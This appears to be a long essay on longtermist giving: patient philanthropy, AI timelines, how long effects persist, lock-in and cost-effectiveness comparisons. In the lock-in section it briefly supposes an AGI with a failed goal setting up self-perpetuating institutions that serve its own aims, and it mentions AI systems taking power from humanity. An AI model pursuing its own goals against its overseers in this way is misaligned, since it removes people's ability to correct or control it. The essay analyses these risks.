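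He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage the other risks. This is a large omission, because AI accounts for about 60% of Ord's estimate of total risk. Shulman gave a related reason for expecting later risk to be low. Part of that risk comes from the chance that AI arrives after this century, and people who have already survived its arrival won't face that danger again.

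Surviving the arrival of AI would not be enough to secure a long future. If the risk from AI then disappeared but the other 6.7 percentage points of Ord's estimate recurred every century, humanity would last about 15 more centuries on average. AI would also have to help lower those other risks, perhaps by making new diseases much easier to detect and treat.

A donor doesn't need to be confident that this will happen. If there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth at least 16 centuries. Thorstad's result therefore seems to me a good reason to distrust astronomical figures not adjusted for later risk, but a weak reason to give up on prevention. It also does little to support electoral reform or animal advocacy on long-term grounds, because if humanity has only five centuries left, better institutions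 and wider moral concern can improve only that period.

### Saving the money

Dickens and Stafforini also disagreed about what to do if long-term work is better but nobody yet knows how to do it. Dickens would invest the money so that people can spend it later, once they know how to do that work. Stafforini answered that if people neglect the near-term risks, there may be nobody left to spend it.

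The economist Philip Trammell has developed the argument for waiting, known as patient philanthropy. At a 5% annual return in the stock market, $1,000 grows to more than $125,000 in a century and about $17 million in two, according to a 2020 podcast episode, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, adds a strategic reason to wait. Patient donors can save while impatient donors who care about the same cause fund today's work. In the simplest cases, the patient donors spend nothing early and the impatient ones spend nothing later. The impatient donors gain too, because they can spend everything now and leave later funding to the patient ones.

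However, a government might seize a fund, or its trustees might gradually abandon its purpose. A fund that earns 5% a year will be about 130 times as large after a century, but if it also has a 2% chance each year of being lost in one of these ways, it will on average be only about 17 times as large.

Having 17 times the money later does more good than spending now only if enough risk is left. Suppose each dollar removes the same fraction of the risk that exists when it is spent. If risk is one in six both this century and afterwards, waiting does 17 times as much good. If the later risk is only 1%, waiting does about 12% less good than spending now, even with the extra money. Waiting therefore makes much more sense for people who expect most of the danger to come later than for people who believe we live in a time of perils.

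The assumption about what each dollar buys is also a guess. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which defends waiting, concedes that no simple model or empirical finding shows how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. The cost could rise as people use up the easiest opportunities, or fall as they learn what works.

Spending now can also be an investment. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion to poor people who put it in an index fund, where it grows just as it would have for the donor. Similarly, an existential risk researcher whom a donor trains today may train ten others. For waiting a century to be worthwhile, a foundation has to do more good than it would by either investing in people this way or spending the money on pandemic defences now.

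A reserve for emergencies is easier to defend than a plan to wait for centuries. Founders Pledge started a patient philanthropy fund in 2021, and Inside Philanthropy (2021) reported a goal of $100 million. Trammell, who helped manage the fund, expected it to do the most good after a sharp rise in need or a fall in other funding. Supporting nuclear peace work after the MacArthur Foundation left the field would have been a reasonable test of this approach.

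### If AI arrives before the reforms

A century may be far too long to plan around. In early 2025, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, and even more seriously the idea of an intelligence explosion, a very rapid increase in what AI systems can do. Progress since then has given him little reason to push those dates back, and forecasters who expected AI to win olympiad gold in the 2030s had already predicted too late a date.

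Donors had begun to plan around such dates by 2026. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, used a median of seven years until a "singularity", after which he assumed his money would no longer matter. Such a forecast could easily be wrong by a decade, but even a roughly correct one weakens the case for reforms that take a generation.

For illustration, suppose the chance that the decisive choices about AI have not yet been made halves every seven years. A change that takes two years has an 82% chance of arriving in time. A reform that takes ten years, which would be fast for a new voting system, has a 37% chance. One that works by educating children who will hold office in 28 years has a 6% chance.

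Slow reform could still matter after those choices. On Ord's figures, about two-fifths of this century's risk comes from something other than AI, and a better-run government might reduce it. But if the arrival of AI goes very well, reform could be unnecessary because AI systems may manage the remaining risks better than any parliament. If it goes badly enough, the reformed institutions will no longer exist. Slow reform is most valuable if AI develops gradually and people keep governing themselves much as they do now, which is only one of several possible futures a donor should consider.

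The same dates also affect how much to save for later giving. Dickens wanted to spread his giving evenly over the years before the singularity, because early gifts can build on each other while later ones benefit from better information. If the singularity were equally likely to be five or ten years away, he would give 15% of his starting fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. With his actual median of seven years, he would give about 20% in the first year and less each year after. The model leaves out investment returns, which he assumed would be about 5% a year.

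MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson expect much higher returns. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they discuss returns of perhaps 10 to 100 times for donors who invest with transformative AI in mind. They argue that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, when AI systems could do the work that charities now struggle to hire people for. MacAskill worries that this plan would fail if large-scale giving depends on years of learning from experience, which AI labour could not speed up. He also thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

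Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away about 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. She recommends 30–50%, mainly because many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow as fast as the large donor's. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's funding, but if everyone's wealth grows tenfold and the others start giving, the same donor's $10 billion might be 1% of the total. This argument is weaker if there are still excellent projects that nobody else wants to fund. A commenter quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who called MacAskill's position "bonkers" because by the time the money is available, people may be dead, have lost control, or have more funding than they can use.

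Carol N thinks MacAskill and Mowshowitz disagree partly because they value survival differently. MacAskill believes the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so he gives more weight to having money when people choose among them. Mowshowitz gives more weight to humanity surviving until then.

Smaller donors have a simpler reason to give early. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year, once people who became rich from AI begin to give. An extra $100,000 would make up 9% of its budget this year but only 1% next year. Giving the money this year could also help the charity prepare to use the larger sum. *We need unhobbled donors* makes a similar point about policy groups, which ideally need years to earn officials' trust. A donor who starts giving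 in 2029 can't make up for that lost time.

Some institutions change quickly. Alex HT pointed out to Dickens that very fast institutional reform would count as near-term work. Britain set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 and turned it into an institute for testing AI models later that year, although the institute began without any legal power to stop a company from releasing a model. Changing a company's safety rules or an agency's instructions takes fewer people than changing a constitution, but such changes are also easier to reverse.

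A crisis can speed up even treaties. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But their diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so much of the work was already done. In January 2026, Forethought published MacAskill's proposal for a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion. Governments may ignore it for now, but if an accident with AI made them want an agreement, they could start from his proposal.

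## Which changes would last

A treaty that governments sign after an accident may not outlast the officials who negotiated it. Even if it lasts a century, it might make no difference to life in the year 100,000, because governments later abandoned it or would have agreed to something similar anyway. Longtermists call this washing out, and it is one of the main reasons for putting the prevention of extinction ahead of reforms to institutions or values.

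"Washing out" can mean that an effect fades or that it persists in ways nobody can predict. In *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper *The scope of longtermism*, Riley Harris calls the fading "rapid diminution" and uses "washing out" only for the unpredictability. For example, a medieval king who moved his capital may have changed where millions of people live today, but he couldn't have known whether they would be better off.

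### The rate at which effects disappear

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, turns the objection into a model in which someone tries to put the world into a state S, hoping that it will stay in S and would otherwise have stayed out. S could be the existence of an intelligent civilisation, or a constitution that protects some right. The effort has lasting value only if both S and its absence tend to persist. A law fails this test if another parliament would have passed it ten years later, even if it is hard to repeal once passed.

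Tarsney calls anything that ends the effect an exogenous nullifying event. A negative one takes the world out of S, as a repeal or a later extinction would. A positive one puts the world into S even if the original effort failed, as a second campaign for the same law would. After either kind, it no longer matters what the effort achieved. If *r* is the expected number of these events per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−rt), and the effort is worth:

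**gain = p × the sum over all years t of v(t) × e^(−rt)**

Here *p* is how much the effort raises the chance that the world is in S when the count begins, and *v(t)* is how much better S makes year *t*. Tarsney starts the count a thousand years from now, so a reform that disappears within 500 years adds nothing to it.

If *v* is the same every year, the sum is roughly *v* ÷ *r*, and cutting *r* to a tenth makes the effort ten times as valuable. If humanity spreads to other stars at a constant speed, it fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, and *v* grows with that volume. Cutting *r* to a tenth can then make the effort 10,000 times as valuable.

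Tarsney compares a $1 million grant for reducing existential risk with a $1 million grant for public health in poor countries, which would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. The table gives the value of the risk grant as a multiple of the health grant:

| Nullifying events per year (r) | Humanity settles other stars | Humanity stays on Earth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
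| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 47 million | 0.012 |

The grants break even at an *r* of about 1 in 7,400 if humanity settles other stars, and about 1 in 83 million if it doesn't.

These figures use a deliberately low *p*. Tarsney assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, humanity's chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys a proportional share of the work. That makes *p* two in a hundred trillion. The 80,000 Hours guess that $100 billion could buy one percentage point gives a *p* five million times as high. At that *p*, the grant would break even at an *r* of 6% a year, even if humanity never left Earth. So a donor can't choose between bed nets and pandemic defences by considering persistence alone.

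Persistence matters more when both projects aim at the far future. Suppose *r* is 1 in 100,000 for the survival that a pandemic defence protects and 1 in 1,000 for an electoral reform, and the projects are otherwise equal. The pandemic defence is worth a hundred times as much as the reform if humanity stays on Earth, and almost 100 million times as much if it spreads into space. Tarsney suggests that reforms may well have the higher *r*, since people can undo them fairly easily or achieve them later anyway.

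Uncertainty about *r* raises the expected value of the risk grant. Someone who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars, and a further one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is then as low as one in a million, should value the risk grant about 47 times as highly as the health grant. But nearly all of that value depends on a one-in-a-million scenario and on the tiny chance that the grant makes any difference. Tarsney accepts that people who distrust such bets still have a reason to doubt longtermism.

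None of this deals fully with unpredictability. In *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, Webb (2021) models a donor whose forecasts get noisier further into the future, and finds that even a permanent effect can have a finite expected value, possibly lower than that of near-term work. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can justifiably expect any action available today, including preventing extinction, to do noticeable good a billion or more years from now. But a donor could agree with him and remain a longtermist. In Tarsney's space model, for example, 99% of the value arrives within about a million years if *r* is 1 in 100,000.

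### If survival is all that lasts

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi first reply that if only the end of civilisation were permanent, the rule would be to maximise the chance that a civilisation originating from humanity survives. AI systems that displaced humanity could carry on that civilisation, so anyone who holds this view would have to give up work on AI alignment, even though AI is the largest risk on Ord's list.

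They could answer that a civilisation of machines might have no experiences at all, which would make it as worthless as an empty planet. That may be true, but it is a prediction about the quality of a civilisation far in the future. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill asks why someone who can make that prediction couldn't also judge whether a future dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China. The cases differ, since whether anyone has experiences matters much more than which country came out ahead. But a person who separates the cases this way is judging lasting changes one at a time, and can no longer dismiss everything except extinction as unpredictable.

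If humans died out, another civilisation might eventually replace us. Provided most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would develop a technological civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he sees a roughly 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. With both chances at 50%, there is a 25% chance that nothing replaces humanity. If the replacements would be as good as humanity, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears, and the 3.3 percentage points of risk that Ord attributes to engineered pandemics would count as about 0.8.

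There is very little evidence about these chances. Tarsney notes that plausible estimates of how often civilisations arise in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude. A civilisation that replaced humanity might also be much crueller or much kinder than ours.

### A constitution that can check itself

The rest of MacAskill and Assadi's reply is that some changes made this century could last as long as extinction. One route to lock-in uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman worked out the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, and Forethought retells it for a government that already dominates the world:

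1. The government trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce the constitution, for example by making every military and police robot obey it and watch for attempts to build robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it restarts an original copy from time to time to check that they still have the same goal.

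Human institutions have no equivalent of the last two steps. Judges die, and their successors interpret the same words differently. MacAskill compares restarting the original to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, provided each could verify the goals of the other's systems.

Copying protects well against accidents. If each of ten copies has a 10% chance of being lost in a given century, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. But copying doesn't protect against a mistake in the original, because every copy shares it. A system trained in 2040 might also have to rule on whether a kind of mind that nobody had imagined at the time counts as a citizen. Updating the system could change its values, but without updates it might rule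 so badly that the people in charge override it.

The method also assumes that developers can give an AGI a stable goal of their choosing, which they can't yet do reliably. If they try and fail, the effects may also last, because the AGI could set up self-perpetuating institutions that serve its own goals.

New technology has brought down many regimes. MacAskill expects such upheavals to end once civilisation has invented nearly everything it can. But advanced AI would first bring a period of unusually fast invention, so an AI-enforced constitution would be at greatest risk in its first years.

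Someone would also have to want permanent rule, which is easier to believe. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Future rulers could have milder tools, such as extending their own lives indefinitely or designing new citizens, most of them digital, who sincerely approve of the regime.

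Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, partly because it could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. But in his Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he listed the stability claim among the weakest parts of his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Later work by Finnveden and his colleagues is far more detailed, but nobody can test a claim about billions of years.

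### The first division of space

The other mechanism, space settlement, doesn't need a world government. MacAskill estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to launch small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, towards every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it. Each craft would carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. If settlers can hold what they take even against much stronger attackers, the groups that are powerful at launch could keep their shares indefinitely. Auctioning the star systems would instead favour whoever was richest at the time of the auction.

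Faster ships launched later might overtake the early ones, but only if the early ones are slow. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light needs 1,000 years to reach a star 100 light years away, so a ship nine times as fast could leave 500 years later and still arrive centuries earlier. If the early ship travels at 99% of the speed of light, nothing that leaves more than about a year later can get there first.

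The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the most detailed case for defence, in an analysis of war between neighbouring galaxies that Wiblin presents. An attacker in Andromeda would aim a laser using information 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, by which time a moving target could be almost anywhere. A projectile at 90% of the speed of light could steer towards its target, but the defenders would have up to 250,000 years to notice it and nudge it off course. Invasion ships have to slow down on arrival, so they must carry braking fuel and still more fuel to get that fuel up to speed, as an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains.

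These advantages depend heavily on distance. MacAskill and Assadi's claim is about star systems, and neighbouring ones are only a few light years apart. Over four light years, the same projectile would arrive about five months after the light from its launch. The defenders in Millidge's scenario also live in scattered habitats that keep changing course, which uses energy less efficiently than gathering around stars, and settlers who chose efficiency would be easy targets. Defence may well win between galaxies, but the case that it wins between star systems within one galaxy is much weaker.

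Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that close to Earth, by contrast, advances in weapons, mobility and surveillance favour whoever attacks first. A country might also take over without a fight. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, a group that seized the solar system's resources could have a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun, and could outgrow everyone else. The division that lasts might therefore be very unequal from the start.

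Holding territory doesn't preserve values either. A group could keep a galaxy for a billion years while its descendants abandoned everything the founders believed. The first division of territory would still affect the outcome, but each group would need something like the self-checking constitution for its values to last.

### From ten years to for ever

Someone could gain an advantage before these technologies exist and later use them to make it permanent. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a dictator who is initially secure for only 10 years uses that time to become secure for another 20, and is still in power when AGI arrives. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

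A dictator who extends their rule one term at a time can stay in power forever only if the risk of being overthrown falls with each extension. If the risk were 20% every term, the dictator would have only an 11% chance of lasting ten terms. If it started at 20% and halved each term, the chance of never being overthrown would be about 65%. Advanced AI might produce such a decline in risk, but no past ruler has achieved one.

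The same reasoning strengthens the case for reform. Suppose an electoral reform wins in 2027 and has a 2% chance of repeal each year. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is about two in a billion, so in Tarsney's model it is practically worthless. But if lock-in comes in 2045, the reform only has to last 18 years, which it has about a 70% chance of doing. It would also have to influence what gets locked in, which is much more doubtful.

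MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have shaped the far future. Their constitution has kept recognisably liberal values in place for over two centuries, and their influence will last far longer if the United States leads in AI and builds a lasting world order on those values. They could hardly have planned this, though, and they are an unusually successful example; France, for comparison, has had more than a dozen constitutions since 1791.

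MacAskill doesn't treat lock-in as certain. He expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, to fall by only about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI takeover.

### The exchange of May 2026

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) described a shift among longtermists towards dangers such as a small group using AI to seize power. She thought there were some good reasons for it. AI systems have turned out to understand human aims fairly well, and AI has advanced at a pace that lets ambitious people plan ahead but leaves governments little time to stop them.

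But Hutchinson had a strong intuition that almost nothing people do now predictably affects the very distant future, with preventing extinction as the clear exception. She didn't fully trust this intuition, because the world after advanced AI may be too different for past experience to be a guide. She ended up inclined to give other risks somewhat more priority than she used to, but she worried that she was just following the people around her.

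MacAskill replied the next day. He gave a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. This is lower than the 1–5% he had given for extinction in 2025, but the event is narrower, since another species might evolve and settle space instead. He also expects that AI systems that took power from humanity would essentially always settle space. He gave a more than 50% chance that an event by 2100 will meaningfully affect the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation. He added that the chance is lower for predictable effects, but not by enough to change his conclusion.

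The gap between 1% and 50% exaggerates the difference in what is at stake, because the rarer event would destroy nearly everything, while the likelier one might change the future's value only a little. Suppose the likelier event would raise or lower that value by 20%, and that people who try to improve the outcome push it the right way 55% of the time. The expected benefit is then 50% × 20% × 10% (55% minus the 45% of the time they push it the wrong way), or 1% of the future's value, about the same as removing the whole risk of the rarer event. If they push the right way 75% of the time, the benefit is 5%. MacAskill's figures therefore don't resolve Hutchinson's doubt about whether anyone can tell which way to push.

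A commenter, Jari, asked whether the figure of under 1% allowed for mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then kill other mammals along with humans. That would leave fewer species that could evolve to replace us.

Ben Millwood questioned whether preventing extinction is as permanent as Hutchinson assumed. Unless the time of perils ends, people who prevent an extinction have only delayed it. If Ord's estimated risk of 1 in 6 per century continued, *r* would be about 0.0018 a year, about 13 times too high for Tarsney's risk grant to break even in the space model. Many people who prioritize preventing extinction expect space settlement to end the danger, because no single disaster could reach all the settlers. Millwood pointed out that if settlement can make humanity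 permanent, it might also make human ideas and social structures permanent.

He accepted that someone could still reasonably expect only survival to last. Early humans spread across the world and their descendants are still there, but nobody speaks the languages they brought. Settlers in space could survive too while their values kept changing. Such continued change is harder to believe in if they can store an exact copy of a mind and consult it a million years later.

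Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, argued that campaigning for a permanent change might make only a temporary difference. Suppose the European Union bans battery cages for hens and never repeals the ban. He guessed that advocacy brings the end of cages forward by 3 to 10 years, so after that the hens would have been out of cages anyway. In Tarsney's terms, whatever would have ended the cages without advocacy is a positive nullifying event.

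The same test applies to direct work. If somebody else would have built a pandemic defence two years later, a donor who pays for it now protects humanity only during those two years. On Ord's figures, the existential risk from engineered pandemics over that period is about 0.07%.

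## Comparing the options for the next dollar or career

Two years of protection against engineered pandemics, a slightly lower chance of war and a slightly kinder future have no obvious common unit. The formula from *Beyond Existential Risk*, in which the future is worth P × K, provides one. Raising P by a small amount *d* adds *d* × K to the expected value of the future. Raising K by a fraction *f* adds P × *f* × K. The two gains are equal when:

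**f = d ÷ P**

Ord estimates total existential risk at 1 in 6, so P, the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, is 5 in 6. Raising P by 0.1 percentage points is worth as much as making the surviving future 0.12% better, and eliminating existential risk is worth as much as making it 20% better.

K cancels out, so the donor can use this break-even rule without knowing how good the future will be. Risk after this century usually cancels out too. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) assumes that humanity's chance of surviving later centuries is the same whichever project the donor chooses, so later risk reduces both gains by the same proportion. High later risk therefore weakens the case for funding pandemic defences over bed nets, but not the case for funding them over a change in values that would last as long as civilisation does.

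The rule fails if K is close to zero, because even a tiny improvement is then a huge fraction of K. It also assumes that a future saved from catastrophe would be as good as any other, which may be false. In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best feasible one. A badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average future is worth 10%, but a project that prevents a catastrophe has probably done so in the badly run world, so the future it saves is worth only 1.9% on average.

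This correlation favours work on whatever makes a world badly run. In the same example, removing all the risk from the badly run world would raise its expected value from 0.62% to 1%, while turning it into the well-run world would raise that value to 18.6%. No donor can pay for a change that large, but a reform that slightly improved government would have the same kind of benefit on a smaller scale. The correlation is weaker if catastrophes are mostly bad luck.

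Forethought also argues that mediocre futures are a much larger problem than catastrophes. If P is 80% and the average surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, removing 1% of the shortfall in value does 36 times as much good as removing 1% of existential risk. But the first means raising K from 10% to 10.9%, a 9% improvement, while the second means raising P from 80% to 80.2%, which the break-even rule equates to a 0.25% improvement in K. The ratio of 36 reflects the room for improvement, so the donor still has to ask whether the first change is more than 36 times as hard to achieve as the second.

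Forethought estimates that the problem of mediocre futures is about 100 times larger and 10–100 times more neglected, but 10–100 times less tractable. Multiplying these estimates, which it calls rough, gives work on this problem a 10- to 1,000-fold advantage. Forethought concludes only that the two kinds of work are "at least in the same ballpark", and says that if its case fails, tractability is the most likely reason.

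### Three projects at a billion dollars each

The value of indirect work is the product of two quantities:

**fall in risk per dollar = (change in the factor per dollar) × (change in risk per unit of the factor)**

In the toy model of war, each one-point drop in the chance of a great-power war lowers existential risk by 0.05 points. If $1 billion of diplomacy lowers the chance of war by 0.1 points, it lowers existential risk by 0.005 points. For a project that changes values, we similarly multiply the improvement in K if the change lasts by the chance that it lasts. We then multiply by P to get the same unit as the reduction in existential risk.

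Existential risk researchers typically estimate that an effective direct-work project lowers risk by 0.001 to 0.1 percentage points per $1 billion. Laura Duffy of the think tank Rethink Priorities took this range from surveys of those researchers, and her colleague Clatterbuck (2024) reports it in the talk *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*. The 80,000 Hours guess of $100 billion for one percentage point equals 0.01 points per $1 billion, which is the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

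The table applies that range to pandemic defences. All the other inputs are invented.

| Project | Inputs (low, middle, high) | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic defences | Fall in risk: 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 points | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Diplomacy | Fall in the chance of war: 0.01, 0.1, 1 points. Fall in risk for each of those points: 0.02, 0.05, 0.17 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.17 |
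| Animal advocacy | Improvement in K if it lasts: 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3%. Chance that it lasts and would not have happened anyway: 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 0.000025 | 0.0008 | 0.025 |

The last three columns give the rise in P, or its equivalent, in percentage points per $1 billion. On the middle estimates, pandemic defences do twice as much good as diplomacy and 12 times as much as animal advocacy. But the ranges overlap so much that any of the projects could come first.

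The case for funding diplomacy depends most on how much the money would lower the chance of war. Estimates of that effect vary a hundredfold, while estimates of how much war adds to existential risk vary less than ninefold. With the other inputs at their middle values, diplomacy becomes a better use of money than pandemic defences if $1 billion lowers the chance of war by more than 0.2 percentage points. Finding out whether outside funding has ever prevented a war would therefore help more than learning exactly how much war adds to existential risk.

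The estimate for animal advocacy depends most on the chance that the change lasts. On the middle estimates, advocacy is worth more than pandemic defences if that chance is above 12%. Someone who expects values to become locked in within decades might accept a chance that high, while someone who shares Hutchinson's intuition that almost everything fades would put the chance far lower. These two people could agree about everything else and still differ a hundredfold on what advocacy is worth.

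The effect of electoral reform, which the donor is considering, has no natural unit like the chance of war. The hypothetical campaign described earlier lowered existential risk by 0.002 percentage points in expectation. If it cost $200 million, it would be as cost-effective as the middle estimate for pandemic defences. If it also made the future 0.0024% better given that humanity survives, it could cost twice as much and be equally cost-effective.

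The comparison flatters pandemic defences in one respect, because the researchers' range describes projects that *work*. In one of Duffy's scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and the effect is good 55% of the time. If the harm would be half as large as the good, the expected effect is:

**0.2 × (0.55 − 0.45 × 0.5) = 6.5% of the effect of a success**

That discount lowers the middle estimate for pandemic defences to 0.00065 points, below both of the other projects. Applying it to all three would restore the original order, so a donor needs to know which projects are most likely to fail or backfire. Clatterbuck thinks the effects of giving a hospital protective equipment are fairly easy to guess, while the effects of changing American democracy are not. She also warns that measures to prevent nuclear war could make it more likely, because people react to them in complicated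 ways.

An indirect project can also raise risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers a programme that speeds up science by one year, exposing people to dangerous technology for an extra year. To lower extinction risk overall, the programme would also have to cut the annual risk by about 2%. The paper's working assumption is a cut of about 0.26%, roughly an eighth of that. This calculation leaves out the other benefits of science, which may be large.

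### Hospitals as a defence against extinction

The best-quantified case for indirect work comes from public health. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated what it would be worth to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. In 2014 only a third of countries reported that they met the required standard. Meeting it would help countries detect new diseases sooner and treat patients better, whether the disease came from nature, an accident or an attack.

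The World Bank had estimated that this would cost $1.9–3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the cost over a century at $250 billion, including maintenance and occasional upgrades. They assumed that the spending would cut extinction risk by only 1%, because anyone trying to cause extinction would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical treatment. They then divided the cost by the number of life-years saved, counting extinction as a loss of about 10^16 life-years, roughly equal to a population of ten billion lasting a million years or more.

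The remaining input is the chance that a pathogen causes extinction in the coming century, for which they used three methods:

| Basis for the estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An informal survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 |
| Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 |
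| Extrapolation from deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 |

The cost per life-year varies more than 12,000-fold, entirely because estimates of the chance of extinction differ. Even the highest figure is far below the estimated cost of at least $250,000 per life-year for protection against smaller biological attacks. Greaves and Tarsney find the argument convincing, and note that on most of these risk estimates the project does more good per dollar than bed nets and cash transfers, even if its only benefit is preventing extinction.

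The result depends on how much weight distant generations get. With a 5% annual discount rate, the cost rises to $1,300–$52,000 per life-year on the survey's estimates and to at least $190,000 on the other two methods. Rich countries typically accept health spending of up to $100,000 per life-year. A government that discounts the future at this rate would therefore have to rely on the survey to justify the spending, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the survey as probably subjective and unreliable.

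Bed nets are also an easier benchmark to beat than other work on existential risk. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. If spending $250 billion on better health systems cut that risk by 1%, it would remove 0.033 percentage points, or about 0.00013 points per $1 billion. The middle estimate for direct work is 75 times as high. If better health systems instead cut extinction risk by 20%, the World Bank's figure for ordinary pandemics, the estimate for direct work would be only about four times as high. The comparison therefore depends more on the assumed 1%, which nobody has measured, than on the detailed cost estimates.

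Millett and Snyder-Beattie point to a much cheaper option, a larger body to support the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2017 the convention's support office cost less than $1 million, while its counterpart for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. Funding a biological weapons body with the chemical weapons budget for a century would cost $7.7 billion at constant prices, about 3% of the cost of the health systems. It would be the better purchase if it removed more than 0.03% of the extinction risk from pathogens, though governments would have to agree to it.

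### When other funders want the same thing

Better health systems save lives every year, so governments and development banks already pay for them. Greaves and Tarsney observe that indirect work in general attracts other funders because it benefits people alive now, and that these funders have often taken the easiest opportunities before longtermists get involved.

If returns are logarithmic, an extra $1 billion in a field that already receives $100 billion a year achieves about 1.4% of what doubling the field's funding would. A donation may also displace other money. If a donor pays for a clinic that the health ministry had planned to build, the effect of the gift is whatever the ministry does with the money it saves.

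In *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk*, 80,000 Hours guesses, for a similar reason, that work on risk factors generally lowers risk less than work on the risks themselves, but adds that this is "by no means a hard and fast rule".

Popular goals also have an advantage, as Forethought admits when it discusses the weaknesses of its own case. Persuading a government to spend more on pandemics may only require showing it how large the danger is, whereas persuading it to care about digital minds means changing what people value. If a $10 million campaign had a 10% chance of moving $1 billion of public money into pandemic defences, it would move $100 million on average, ten times its cost. Lobbying for a goal that everyone shares may therefore be a good use of money even if funding that goal directly is not.

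Lack of interest in a subject can also help. Hardly anyone has a fixed position on how to divide resources outside the solar system, so a sensible proposal might meet little resistance. That advantage would disappear once companies or countries had something to gain.

### Where effort goes now

Existential risk funding has changed quickly, especially for AI. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated list of grantmakers, gives these figures for the five that expect to give most in 2026:

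| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Together they expect to give about $1.7 billion, more than three times as much as in 2025. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar for AI safety would do about 30% as much good as it did a year earlier. This is a rough guide, because new dangers and research ideas can make a field more productive as it grows.

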